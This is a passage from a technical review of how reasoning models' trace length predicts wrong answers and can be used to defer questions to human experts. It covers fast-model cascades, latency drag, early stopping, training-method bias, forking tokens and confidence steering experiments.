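| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 43,500 | 59,200 |

One of the two OpenAI models on the list used more than twice as many tokens when it was wrong as when it was right. So although the signal was weaker in o3, length can still be informative in the company's later models on some kinds of question. But the averages for right answers come from very few attempts, in one case only one. Most of the problems the models solved were also among the ten that mathematicians had already solved, so the gap may largely reflect the difference between solved and open problems. Because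 even the best model failed on almost 90% of the problems, a deferral system would have to send nearly all of them to an expert.

*Medmarks* found the same tendency on medical questions, where selected reasoning models of various sizes from several providers typically generated more tokens when they were wrong. The comparison does not include a deferral curve. In some cases, the token limit accounts for part of the difference. MiroThinker 1.5 30B, one of two models with an unusually large share of very long wrong answers, reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens in 13% of its evaluations.

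*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) is closer to the "Ask" experiment, but its model answers questions about images. The system first refuses questions on which the model's reasoning reaches no clear answer, then refuses those with the longest remaining chains of thought. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the system answered 62.7% of all questions with 93.8% accuracy when it refused the longest 20%. Refusing the longest 30% lowered the share answered to 54.9% and raised accuracy only to 94.2%. The extra refusals therefore improved accuracy little, as in DeepSeek-R1's curve beyond 7.5%. However, the chains were far shorter than in the mathematics experiment. Even the extended ones that ended without an answer averaged only 124 tokens.

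*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) discards reasoning traces above a fixed length on two years of AIME problems, controlling for differences between questions. A cutoff of 12,000 words gave better results than no cutoff in both years, and one of 10,000 words worked best on AIME 2024. Much lower cutoffs quickly became harmful because they threw away many right answers. A deferral system would send those answers to the expert instead of losing them, so setting the threshold too low would use up the expert's time.

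## Adding a fast model to cut the waiting time

The length of a trace is known only once the model has written it, so deferring by length saves no time on the questions that go to the expert. Those questions take the longest, because they are deferred for their long traces. On the 500 hard MATH questions, Zellinger and Thomson measured an average of 126 seconds per question for Qwen3, 90 for DeepSeek-R1 and 68 for o3. At its average speed of about 86 tokens per second, Qwen3 would take nearly seven minutes to write 35,000 tokens before the "Ask" system passed the question to a person.

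"Fail Fast, or Ask" adds a faster model before the reasoning model. Zellinger and Thomson used Llama 3.1 405B, which took 12 seconds on average. Its error rate of 30.6% is too high for it to replace the reasoning model, but it can answer the easier questions and send some of the hardest straight to the expert.

### How the system chooses

Llama answers every question first. A second prompt then asks it whether its own answer is true, and the probability that it gives to "true" becomes its confidence score. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method, called P(True), in 2022. The system compares the score with two cut-offs:

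- At or below the lower cut-off, the question goes directly to the expert, which Zellinger and Thomson call failing fast.
- Between the cut-offs, the question goes to the reasoning model, which answers it or defers it by length as in "Ask".
- Above the upper cut-off, the system returns Llama's answer.

Whoever runs the system chooses the overall deferral rate *r* and the share *u* of questions that never reach the reasoning model. Zellinger and Thomson require the reasoning model to defer the same share *r* of the questions it receives. Since it receives 1 − *u* of all questions, Llama has to defer the remainder:

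fail-fast rate = *r* − (1 − *u*) × *r* = *u* × *r*

With 10% overall deferral and half the questions kept from the reasoning model, the fail-fast rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 questions, the 50 on which Llama is least confident go to the expert, the next 500 go to the reasoning model, and Llama answers the other 450. The reasoning model defers the 50 questions with its longest outputs and answers the remaining 450. The length threshold must be set using only the 500 questions that the reasoning model receives, because these tend to have longer traces and a threshold based on all 1,000 would probably defer more than 10% of them.

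The formula is convenient but may not divide the expert's time well. Llama got 153 of the 500 questions wrong and Qwen3 only 14, so Qwen3 must have solved at least 139 of the 153 that Llama missed. Many of the questions that fail fast may therefore not need an expert.

Deferring early can still help when the models have similar weaknesses. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) tested chains of models in which the smaller ones could abstain before a question reached the largest one. On average, this raised the abstention rate by 4.1% but lowered cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%.

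### Time saved and accuracy lost

The table compares the results at three levels of *u* with those from using the reasoning model for every question. AUARC again covers deferral rates from 0% to 20%.

| Reasoning model | Share kept from it (*u*) | AUARC | Change in latency | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 0.96 → 0.93 | −26% | −36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 0.96 → 0.91 | −37% | −46% |
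| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 0.96 → 0.85 | −55% | −64% |
| Qwen3 | 50% | 0.99 → 0.96 | −28% | −2% |
| Qwen3 | 60% | 0.99 → 0.93 | −38% | −12% |
| Qwen3 | 75% | 0.99 → 0.86 | −56% | −30% |
| o3 | 50% | 0.96 → 0.94 | −13% | −15% |
| o3 | 60% | 0.96 → 0.91 | −23% | −25% |
| o3 | 75% | 0.96 → 0.85 | −48% | −44% |

Adding Llama saves little money with Qwen3 because Qwen3 costs only 0.95 cents per question. Llama adds 0.36 cents to every question, including those that Qwen3 still has to answer.

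For Qwen3, the fall in AUARC from 0.99 to 0.96 means that the average error rate among accepted answers rises from about 1% to about 4%, which is worse than the 2.8% Qwen3 gets when it answers everything itself. With the other two models too, even at 50%, the accepted answers are on average less accurate than the reasoning model's own answers with no expert involved. Zellinger and Thomson report that the system needs 15–20% deferral to get its error rate below that of the reasoning model alone. "Ask" brought Qwen3 to about 1% errors with only 7.5% deferral, so the faster system uses much more of the expert's time for a worse result.

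Choosing a faster reasoning model could be a better way to save time. Based on the published averages, DeepSeek-R1 with Llama in front at 50% takes about 66 seconds and costs about 5.1 cents per question, with errors in about 7% of accepted answers. On its own, o3 takes 68 seconds, costs 1.9 cents and has a 3.8% error rate without using an expert. Speeds and prices vary between services and have changed since 2025, but this comparison is worth making before choosing a two-model system.

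A better fast model might lose less accuracy. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested small models that choose actions in the video game Doom, handing their least confident 30% of decisions to a reasoning model. The gain over handing off random decisions closely followed the AUROC of the small model's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Accuracy was a poor guide to AUROC, since five models that were right 54–60% of the time had AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.89. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model matched a large one on simulated household and navigation tasks by handing off about 15% of its decisions. Both experiments used another model as the fallback, so they show how to choose a fast model but provide little evidence about saving an expert's time.

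### Latency drag

A simple calculation overestimates how much time the fast model saves. Every question takes Llama's time, and a share 1 − *u* also takes the reasoning model's time:

average latency = *L*(fast) + (1 − *u*) × *L*(reasoning)

The saving as a share of the original latency is therefore *u* − *L*(fast)/*L*(reasoning). For DeepSeek-R1 with *u* = 50%, this is 0.5 − 12.4/89.7, or 36%, but the measured saving was only 26%. The questions passed to the reasoning model are harder than average, so it writes longer traces for them and takes longer than the average time the formula assumes. Zellinger and Thomson call this effect latency drag.

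The next table applies the formula to all three models at 50%. The predicted savings and the last column are calculated from the published averages, the latter on the assumption that latency drag accounts for the whole shortfall.

| Reasoning model | Average time, all questions | Predicted saving | Reported saving | Implied average time, questions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 s | 36% | 26% | 108 s |
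| Qwen3 | 126 s | 40% | 28% | 155 s |
| o3 | 68 s | 32% | 13% | 92 s |

Failing fast reduces the drag by keeping some of the slowest questions away from the reasoning model, but it removes far fewer questions than Llama answers itself. In the example with 1,000 questions, the reasoning model loses 450 easy questions and only 50 of the hardest, so its average time rises.

Long waits are hard to avoid when deferral depends on trace length, because trace length is a useful signal only if the model writes more on questions it is likely to get wrong. Zellinger and Thomson hope to find a confidence measure for reasoning models that is unrelated to latency.

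The drag also affects cost, since providers charge by the token. For o3, the predicted cost saving at 50% is 31%, but the reported one is 15%, which implies that o3 used about a third more tokens on the questions Llama passed to it than on an average question. So o3 does write more on questions that are hard for Llama, which is evidence against the suggestion that OpenAI's training broke the link between length and difficulty. The few questions that o3 got wrong may not have been the ones that were hard for Llama.

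The time saved also varies between questions. When Llama answers or fails fast, the user waits about 12 seconds, but every question it passes on takes 12 seconds longer than it would have without Llama. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) measured this unevenness in automated scoring of educational assessments. Compared with always using the larger of two GPT models, using the two in sequence cut the median time from 3.4 to 1.2 seconds. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% exceed, fell only from 11.2 to 10.5 seconds.

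### Stopping at the threshold

If length alone decides which questions to defer, a simpler way to save time is to stop generating once a trace passes the threshold *T*, since the question will go to the expert whatever the model writes next. The system can do this by setting the output limit to *T* and treating an unfinished output as a deferral. The deferred questions and the accepted answers stay the same. Zellinger and Thomson did not test a limit this low.

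The average saving per question is the deferral rate times the average number of tokens that the deferred traces would have run past *T*. If Qwen3's threshold is 22,000 tokens at a deferral rate of 7.5%, and the deferred traces would have averaged 27,000 tokens, stopping them at the threshold saves 375 tokens per question, only 3.5% of the average output. The longest waits shrink more. A trace that would have run to 35,000 tokens ends after just over four minutes instead of nearly seven.

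Larger savings require more deferral. *The Shape of Overthinking* applied word limits to 6,000 finished traces from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on AIME problems. A 12,000-word limit saved 32% of the words and cut off 34% of the traces, while an 8,000-word limit saved 48% and cut off 56%. The harm the paper found at much lower limits may come largely from its scoring. At 2,000 words, the reported accuracy fell to 10.0% and 6.7% on the two years of problems. These figures equal 3 and 2 out of 30 questions, which suggests that a question scored zero if all its traces were cut off.

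Bailo's experiment limited reasoning to 4,000 tokens. Google's Gemma 4 26B failed to answer 199 of 600 questions within that limit, while Qwen3.6 failed on only 13. The same limit would have deferred 33% of Gemma's questions and 2% of Qwen's. Bailo counted missing answers as wrong, which gave Gemma an accuracy of 50%, but about 75% of the answers it finished were right. Without reasoning, Gemma got 57% of all 600 questions right. The experiment cannot show how much of the difference between 57% and 75% comes from reasoning and how much from leaving out the unfinished questions.

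Stopping well before *T* would save more, but it requires evidence that an attempt is failing. *The Shape of Overthinking* looked for clusters of backtracking, where the model abandons or redoes earlier steps. At 2,000 words, a rule based on these clusters stopped 22% and 27% of the traces in the two years, but accuracy among the rest was almost the same as with no stopping, so random stopping would have done about as well. At 12,000 words, the rule improved accuracy, but a plain length limit improved it slightly more while dropping a few more traces.

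*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations at every token and estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. Generation stops when this probability falls below the value of the fallback, such as deferring to a human expert. They prove that if the probabilities are exact, this rule does at least as well as always finishing or deciding from the prompt alone. It can do worse than deciding at a fixed later point, because a failing attempt sometimes recovers. On OlympiadBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was right 43% of the time without abstention. When it abstained on 90% of the questions, its accuracy on the rest was 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. The two models they tested were not trained to reason at length, and commercial services do not normally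 give access to activations.

The savings from any such rule depend on how many questions the model cannot solve. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, stopped Qwen3-8B when its confidence failed to rise on schedule. This added little when three quarters of the questions were solvable, but it saved many tokens when half or fewer were. A model that is right 97% of the time would have even less to gain. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), adding a length cut-off to a confidence-based rule reduced wasted computation, though tracking changes in confidence reduced it further.

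Stopping at the threshold loses the draft answer, which the expert might have used. Many deferred answers are right, and checking a solution is often quicker than finding one. At the cut-off, the system could add text that prompts the model for a final answer, as Wang and colleagues do. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that forcing an answer after three quarters of the trace barely reduced accuracy, and that nearly half of the originally right answers stayed right when the model had only the first quarter. But those traces averaged about 2,400 tokens, and drafts from the longest traces on hard questions may be less reliable.

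Stopping also makes the threshold harder to check. If no trace runs past *T*, nobody can see how many deferred answers would have been right, or whether a higher threshold would spare the expert some work. Letting a small random sample of long traces finish would provide that information with little extra computation.

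## Trace length against stated confidence, and why length carries information

Instead of counting tokens, a deferral system could ask the model how sure it is and defer the answers with the lowest stated confidence. Devic and colleagues compared the two scores in a study published in October 2025 and presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They also investigated why length carries information, which bears on whether other models will show the same pattern.

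### Six models and ten sets of questions

All six reasoning models in the study derive from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. Five learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, with training sets ranging from about 1,000 traces for iw-SFT to 1.2 million for OpenThinker3. The sixth, Skywork-OR1, was trained from one of those five, R1-Distill, using reinforcement learning.

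Devic and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random from each of ten sets, most of which test knowledge of medicine, science or trivia. Three prompts asked for the model's confidence in different forms: one of ten phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", a number from 0 to 100, or a list of five guesses with a confidence for each. They measured trace length in the same runs. The table shows the AUROC of each score, with averages over the ten sets and three prompts calculated from the published results. The last column shows a combined score, explained below.

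| Model | Stated confidence | Length | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT-32B | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 0.614 | 0.566 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.695 |
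| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.649 |

The AUROC of trace length was within 0.03 of that of stated confidence for all six reasoning models, slightly higher for four and slightly lower for two. Which score is higher depends on how the prompt asks for confidence. Length had the higher average for every reasoning model with the ten phrases, but stated confidence was ahead for five of the six with the five guesses. For Skywork-OR1, switching from phrases to numbers raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.676 to 0.760, but that of length only from 0.709 to 0.721.

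One likely reason is that stated confidence takes few distinct values. Skywork-OR1 could give any whole number from 0 to 100, but it gave only multiples of five, mostly above 60 and especially 85 and 95. Many answers tie, so a system that has to defer exactly 10% of questions may have to pick at random among hundreds of answers with the same score. Trace length avoids most of these ties because two traces rarely have the same number of tokens.

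Length also works without a question about confidence in the prompt. Devic and colleagues retested models with a prompt that requested only the answer, and the average AUROC of length fell by at most 0.005 for the three 32-billion-parameter models. It fell by 0.017 for one of the two smaller models and rose by 0.008 for the other.

The main runs stopped at 4,096 tokens, which is low for a reasoning model. Unfinished traces may have made length look like a better signal than it is, but they are unlikely to explain most of the result. In separate runs with a limit of 8,192 tokens, length had an average AUROC of 0.728 for OpenThinker2 and 0.693 for Skywork-OR1, compared with 0.735 and 0.720 for the answer-only prompt at 4,096. *U-Space* excluded unfinished outputs and still measured an AUROC of 0.686 for length, averaged over three newer models and four question sets.

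### Where length works well and where it does not

The averages hide large differences between question sets. The next table compares OpenThinker2's results from the runs with the higher limit with those of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model its developers started from. The accuracies come from the main runs with the numeric prompt.

| Question set | Accuracy, OpenThinker2 | AUROC of length, OpenThinker2 | AUROC of length, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
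|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 78% | 0.810 | 0.697 |
| MedQA (medical cases) | 84% | 0.795 | 0.600 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 90% | 0.787 | 0.606 |
| MMLU-Pro NoMath (harder exam questions) | 73% | 0.785 | 0.601 |
| SciQ (school science) | 84% | 0.749 | 0.621 |
| NonambigQA (factual questions) | 54% | 0.746 | 0.589 |
| MediQ (diagnosis from partial facts) | 62% | 0.681 | 0.570 |
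| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 67% | 0.666 | 0.574 |
| Folktexts (income from census data) | 72% | 0.643 | 0.554 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 46% | 0.616 | 0.535 |
| Average | 71% | 0.728 | 0.595 |

Deferral works much less well at 0.62 than at 0.81. If the trace lengths of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, deferring the longest 20% of traces on TriviaQA would catch about half the errors and lower the error rate among the remaining answers from 22% to 13%. On SuperGPQA, it would catch only a quarter of the errors, little more than the fifth expected from random deferral, and lower the rate from 54% to 51%.

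Devic and colleagues warn that length may be a poor score where accuracy is very low. Across the ten sets, both length and stated confidence tended to have lower AUROCs where the model got fewer questions right, and the same happened on the hardest questions in a separate mathematics set. SuperGPQA fits this pattern. NonambigQA is an exception, because length still had an AUROC of 0.746 there even though OpenThinker2 got barely half the questions right.

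Folktexts is a different kind of exception. Each question describes a person using US census data and asks whether their income is above a certain level. Two people with the same description can have different incomes, so some answers are wrong by chance. Even an expert could not identify those answers from the description or the length of the reasoning.

The last column shows why Devic and colleagues say that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning post-training. Before that training, most values are close to 0.5, but on TriviaQA length already had an AUROC of 0.697, which rose to 0.759 with the five-guess prompt. The claim also may not hold for other models, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found length equally informative in reasoning and non-reasoning models on MATH-500.

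Devic and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only Qwen models, so some findings could reflect how Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. Later measurements make this less of a concern for the basic signal. Two of the three models in *U-Space*, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral's Magistral, are unrelated to Qwen. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three multiple-choice sets. Length had an average AUROC of 0.696 and stated confidence 0.745, a wider gap than Devic and colleagues found. Those three commercial models show only summaries of their traces, yet length was slightly more informative for them (0.726) than for the four with full traces (0.674).

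### Adding the two scores

Stated confidence and length are only loosely correlated. Among answers for which OpenThinker2 stated the same confidence, those with shorter traces were more often right. A system can therefore gain by using both, but it cannot add a percentage to a token count directly. Devic and colleagues first standardize each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

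combined score = (*c* − mean of *c*) / SD of *c* − (*L* − mean of *L*) / SD of *L*

where *c* is the stated confidence and *L* the trace length. Suppose a model gives the following four answers, of which only D is wrong, and the expert has time for one.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Trace length (tokens) | Standardized confidence | Standardized length, sign reversed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
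| A (right) | 95% | 1,000 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 2.33 |
| B (right) | 90% | 8,000 | 0.78 | −1.15 | −0.37 |
| C (right) | 65% | 2,000 | −1.18 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| D (wrong) | 70% | 7,000 | −0.78 | −0.82 | −1.60 |

Deferring by length would send B, which has the longest trace, to the expert, and deferring by stated confidence would send C. Both are right. D has the lowest combined score because it is doubtful on both measures, though it has neither the longest trace nor the lowest stated confidence.

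For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, the combined score was better than either part alone in 110 of 120 cases (four models, three prompts and ten question sets). Most of the exceptions were on Folktexts and NonambigQA. For the two smaller models, the published tables show it was better in 44 of 60 cases. The average gain over the better part was about 0.03 for all six models.

A gain of this size is what we would expect from two scores that partly overlap. If both scores have the same AUROC, *a*, and follow normal distributions, then

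AUROC of the sum = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*a*) × √(2 / (1 + *ρ*)))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the scores among answers that are all right or all wrong, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With *a* = 0.73, the sum reaches 0.81 if the scores are independent and stays at 0.73 if they are identical. The observed 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

The gain was less reliable in the tests by Pandey and colleagues. The combined score had the best average of the three, at 0.775, but it beat both parts in only 11 of 21 runs. Equal weighting hurts when one part is nearly useless. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on BIG-Bench Hard, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.532, and adding it to length lowered the AUROC from 0.827 to 0.770. Anyone with a few hundred graded answers could check for this before combining the scores.

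Standardizing needs no answer key, but a live system has to take the means and standard deviations from earlier questions. The combined score also requires prompting the model for its confidence, so it loses one of the practical advantages of using length alone.

### Difficulty as an explanation

The simplest explanation for these results is that hard questions need more steps and also produce more errors. Devic and colleagues tested whether this fully explains the results, using 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, a mathematics collection that labels each problem with a difficulty level based on several ratings by a language model. If length only reflected difficulty, then among problems of the same level it should predict whether an answer is right no better than chance.

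OpenThinker2's trace length and stated confidence both did better than chance at every difficulty level, including level 9, the hardest examined. Length therefore carries some information beyond the rated difficulty. But another model's rating is only a rough measure of how hard a problem is for OpenThinker2, and problems within one level may still differ a lot in how hard it finds them. Devic and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest alternatives such as expert ratings or the number of attempts a model needs to find the answer.

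Yi and colleagues found that wrong attempts were longer than right ones even on the same problem, so their comparison does not depend on such ratings. Together, the two results make it very unlikely that difficulty is the only cause.

Difficulty still contributes, though. Even among right answers, OpenThinker2's average trace length rose steadily with the difficulty level.

### A bias in the training method

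Another possibility is that the usual training method teaches models to write long wrong answers. Many developers train reasoning models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

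GRPO divides the advantage by the length of the answer, so each token receives

weight per token = *A* / *L*

where *A* is the advantage and *L* the number of tokens. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but that is the same for every answer in the group.) If half the answers in a group are right, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. With 1,000 tokens, its penalty is 0.0005 per token. With 10,000 tokens, it is 0.00005, a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. For right answers the effect is reversed, because a short one receives a larger reward per token. Over many training steps, this could make wrong answers longer and right answers shorter, even if length had nothing to do with the model's uncertainty.

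Liu and colleagues identified this bias in 2025 and proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length. Devic and colleagues used their code to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the harder MATH problems with each method, and compared the two versions after 192 training steps. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter responses. These are some of the AUROCs.

| Score and question set | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
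|---|---|---|---|
| Length, average of ten sets | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.591 |
| Length, TriviaQA | 0.538 | 0.643 | 0.683 |
| Length, NonambigQA | 0.434 | 0.477 | 0.516 |
| Length, Folktexts | 0.667 | 0.637 | 0.628 |
| Stated confidence, average of ten sets | 0.618 | 0.559 | 0.569 |

Length improved as a signal at least as much with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by length, as with GRPO. If that division were the main cause, removing it should have removed most of the improvement. Devic and colleagues conclude that the bias does not fully explain the signal.

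The evidence for this is weak, however, because all the averages are close to 0.5. With 1,000 questions per set, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, and an average of ten has one of about 0.006. The difference between the two methods is also 0.006, so it could easily be chance. The improvement of about 0.03 over the untrained model is probably not due to the choice of questions, but each method was trained only once, so it is unknown how much the result would vary between runs. Neither version came near the AUROC of about 0.73 that length reached in the stronger reasoning models, so the experiment cannot settle where the rest of that signal comes from.

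All six reasoning models in the main comparison are also connected to GRPO. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, and all six learned from R1's traces, directly or through R1-Distill, so they could have inherited the bias by imitation. Devic and colleagues raise this possibility for Skywork-OR1, whose developers removed the division by length but started from R1-Distill.

That pair of models nevertheless provides better evidence than the small experiment. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.672 in R1-Distill to 0.715 in Skywork-OR1, and from 0.680 to 0.720 with the answer-only prompt. Some of the original signal may be inherited, but further reinforcement learning strengthened it without any division by length. Hochlehnert and colleagues likewise found that the difference in length was larger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation. R1-Distill and Skywork-OR1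 are still only one pair, and the increase could depend on other details of Skywork-OR1's training.

### Forking tokens

The explanation that Devic and colleagues favour concerns words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait". These tend to appear at points where the model could easily have continued in a different way. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and *p* is the probability of each. If one token is certain, the entropy is zero. If *k* tokens are equally likely, it is log *k*. A forking token is one that appears, on average, where the entropy is high. For "maybe" in Skywork-OR1, the average was 1.16, about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

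For each question set, Devic and colleagues took the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy and counted how often any of them occurred in each trace. They left out tokens that appeared in fewer than 20 responses, since these might be answers to particular questions. In the two reasoning models they examined, the rank correlation between this count and trace length was typically well above 0.8. The table compares the AUROCs of the two scores, averaged over the ten sets.

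| Model | Length | Forking tokens | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.606 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.702 |

In the reasoning models, the two scores performed almost equally well and combining them added very little, so they seem to carry nearly the same information, unlike length and stated confidence. Even a single token could do well. For OpenThinker2, the best token in each set averaged 0.724, and in seven of the ten sets it was "maybe". The average is somewhat too favourable because Devic and colleagues chose the best token using the same answers on which they measured it.

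These results fit a plausible account of how uncertainty lengthens a trace. When several continuations are about equally likely, the model may write "maybe" or "wait" and start on an alternative. A trace with many such points becomes long, and its answer is less likely to be right because no path was clearly more likely than the others.

However, a high correlation between the count and the length is not strong evidence for this account. A longer text contains more of almost every common word, so a count of "the" would also correlate with length and would probably predict errors. Devic and colleagues added the 50 tokens to the count one at a time, starting from the highest entropy, and found that the AUROC rose until it matched that of length. The AUROC could rise this way just because a count of more words tracks length more closely. A more convincing test would compare the density of forking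 tokens in right and wrong traces of the same length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for length and question, and found that hedging words were denser in wrong traces on one set of tasks but not clearly on another.

Devic and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning creates the signal by raising the entropy at forking tokens, which would encourage a model to explore. They cite other researchers who observed such a rise during training, but their own lists don't show one. The word "considering" had an average entropy of 2.05 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 1.24 in Skywork-OR1, and the averages for "sometimes" were 2.10 and 1.19. The models may use these words in different contexts, so the comparison neither supports nor refutes the idea.

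### Changing confidence to see what happens to length

All of this evidence is correlational. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) also reports that longer traces go with lower confidence on average in models that answer questions about images, but a correlation cannot show that low confidence makes a trace longer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* by changing a model's internal confidence while it was reasoning.

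Cheng and colleagues used Olmo 3, Qwen3 and the same R1-Distill that Devic and colleagues had tested, all with 32 billion parameters. The models answered up to 200 questions from each of five sets, four times per question. The researchers located every sentence in which a model reached an answer and could plausibly have stopped. On average, the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace, but in roughly 87% of traces every proposed answer was the same. Much of a long trace can therefore consist of checking an answer that doesn't change.

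To find an internal measure of confidence, the researchers interrupted the trace after a proposed answer and added the start of a sentence in which the model rates its confidence from 0 to 9. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and subtracted the average for 100 proposals with low ratings from the average for 100 with high ratings. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. In a technique called steering, adding this direction to the activations while the model runs should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

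Steering changed the stated ratings as intended. Subtracting the direction lowered them by 3.3 to 5.2 points on the ten-point scale, and adding it raised them by about one point, since most were already near the top. Steering also changed what the model wrote next, although the direction came only from confidence ratings. After a proposed answer, subtracting the direction raised the probability of "wait", "but" or a similar word coming next by 0.36 to 0.42, and adding it lowered that probability by 0.22 to 0.34.

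Cheng and colleagues then let the models continue from a proposed answer partway through the trace, steering every new token towards higher or lower confidence. Steering towards higher confidence made the rest of the trace 1,323 tokens shorter on average, with about four fewer proposals. Steering towards lower confidence made it 2,511 tokens longer, with nearly five more. Accuracy changed little either way. The steered and unsteered continuations started from the same text, so neither the difficulty of the question nor the quality of the earlier reasoning can explain the difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that confidence affects length. *U-Space* reports that steering towards uncertainty by a different method also made models hesitate, even on simple questions, but it illustrates this mainly with examples.

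Raising confidence from the first token reduced accuracy more. Even weak steering shortened traces by 8.4% to 20.0% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. On AIME 2026 problems, Olmo 3's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Starting the steering only after 5,000 tokens avoided most of the accuracy loss but shortened traces by only 3.0% to 10.4%. Cheng and colleagues think the model commits too early to a poor approach if its confidence is high from the start.

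The experiment also shows how deferral based on trace length could fail. Steering can shorten a trace by more than a thousand tokens without making its answer more likely to be right. Length is useful only while the confidence that shortens a trace is related to accuracy, so anything that raises the model's confidence without improving its answers would let more errors pass the threshold.

The experiment may also help explain why combining stated confidence with length works better than using either alone. Cheng and colleagues measured how far the unsteered activations in Olmo 3 and Qwen3 pointed in the confidence direction. The rank correlations between this measure and whether the model stopped after a proposal were 0.49 and 0.64, respectively. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlations were still 0.36 and 0.58, whereas the stated ratings had almost no relation to stopping.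 The length of a trace may therefore reflect doubts missing from the model's stated confidence.

Cheng and colleagues caution that steering shows what effect the direction can have, but not how much a model relies on it in normal use. They also found traces in which a model stopped reasoning and answered while still expressing doubt, so low confidence does not always lead to a longer trace. In R1-Distill, the unsteered activations had no correlation with stopping, even though steering worked. Length also had its lowest AUROC on R1-Distill among the four larger reasoning models that Devic and colleagues tested. Unlike Olmo 3 and Qwen3, R1-Distill learned to reason only by imitation. Cheng and colleagues propose tracking the direction through training to find out whether reinforcement learning strengthens its link to stopping.

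## What happens when the questions or the model change

A deferral system's operator chooses the threshold using one set of questions and one version of a model, but both can change once the system is in use. Two studies from 2026 show that the effect of such changes depends heavily on the details. One tested the same models on several kinds of questions, and the other compared different models on the same questions.

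### Eight models on five sets of questions

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi tested eight configurations of open models on 1,171 questions. Four were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with its reasoning mode on and off. Both modes use the same weights, so any difference between them comes from writing a reasoning trace, not from training. The other four were two sizes of Olmo-3-Think, which reasons, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, which does not.

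Three of the question sets, MATH-500, AIME and AMC, have numerical answers. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options each, and MMLU-Pro questions have ten. Each model answered every question eight times, which gave 74,944 answers of at most 32,768 tokens each.

A program graded the answers by exact match, comparing the number or option letter with the answer key. This matters in a test of length because some graders instead measure how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer. They can give a long, correct answer a low score because most of its words are not in the reference. Length would then seem to predict the model's mistakes when it was predicting the grader's. Althoubi cites Santilli and colleagues, who found in 2025 that token count did well as a confidence score under graders of this kind and ranked last under one that ignores length.

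Exact matching leaves two smaller problems. The Gemma models sometimes gave a computed value where the question asked for a letter, and the program marked these responses wrong. They made up 7% of Gemma-3-12B's responses on GPQA-Diamond and tended to be long, which makes length look like a somewhat better signal than it is for Gemma on multiple choice. On AIME, between 25% and 35% of the reasoning models' errors were missing answers, mostly from traces that hit the token limit. A system can detect missing answers without measuring length. On MATH-500, they were at most 11% of any model's errors.

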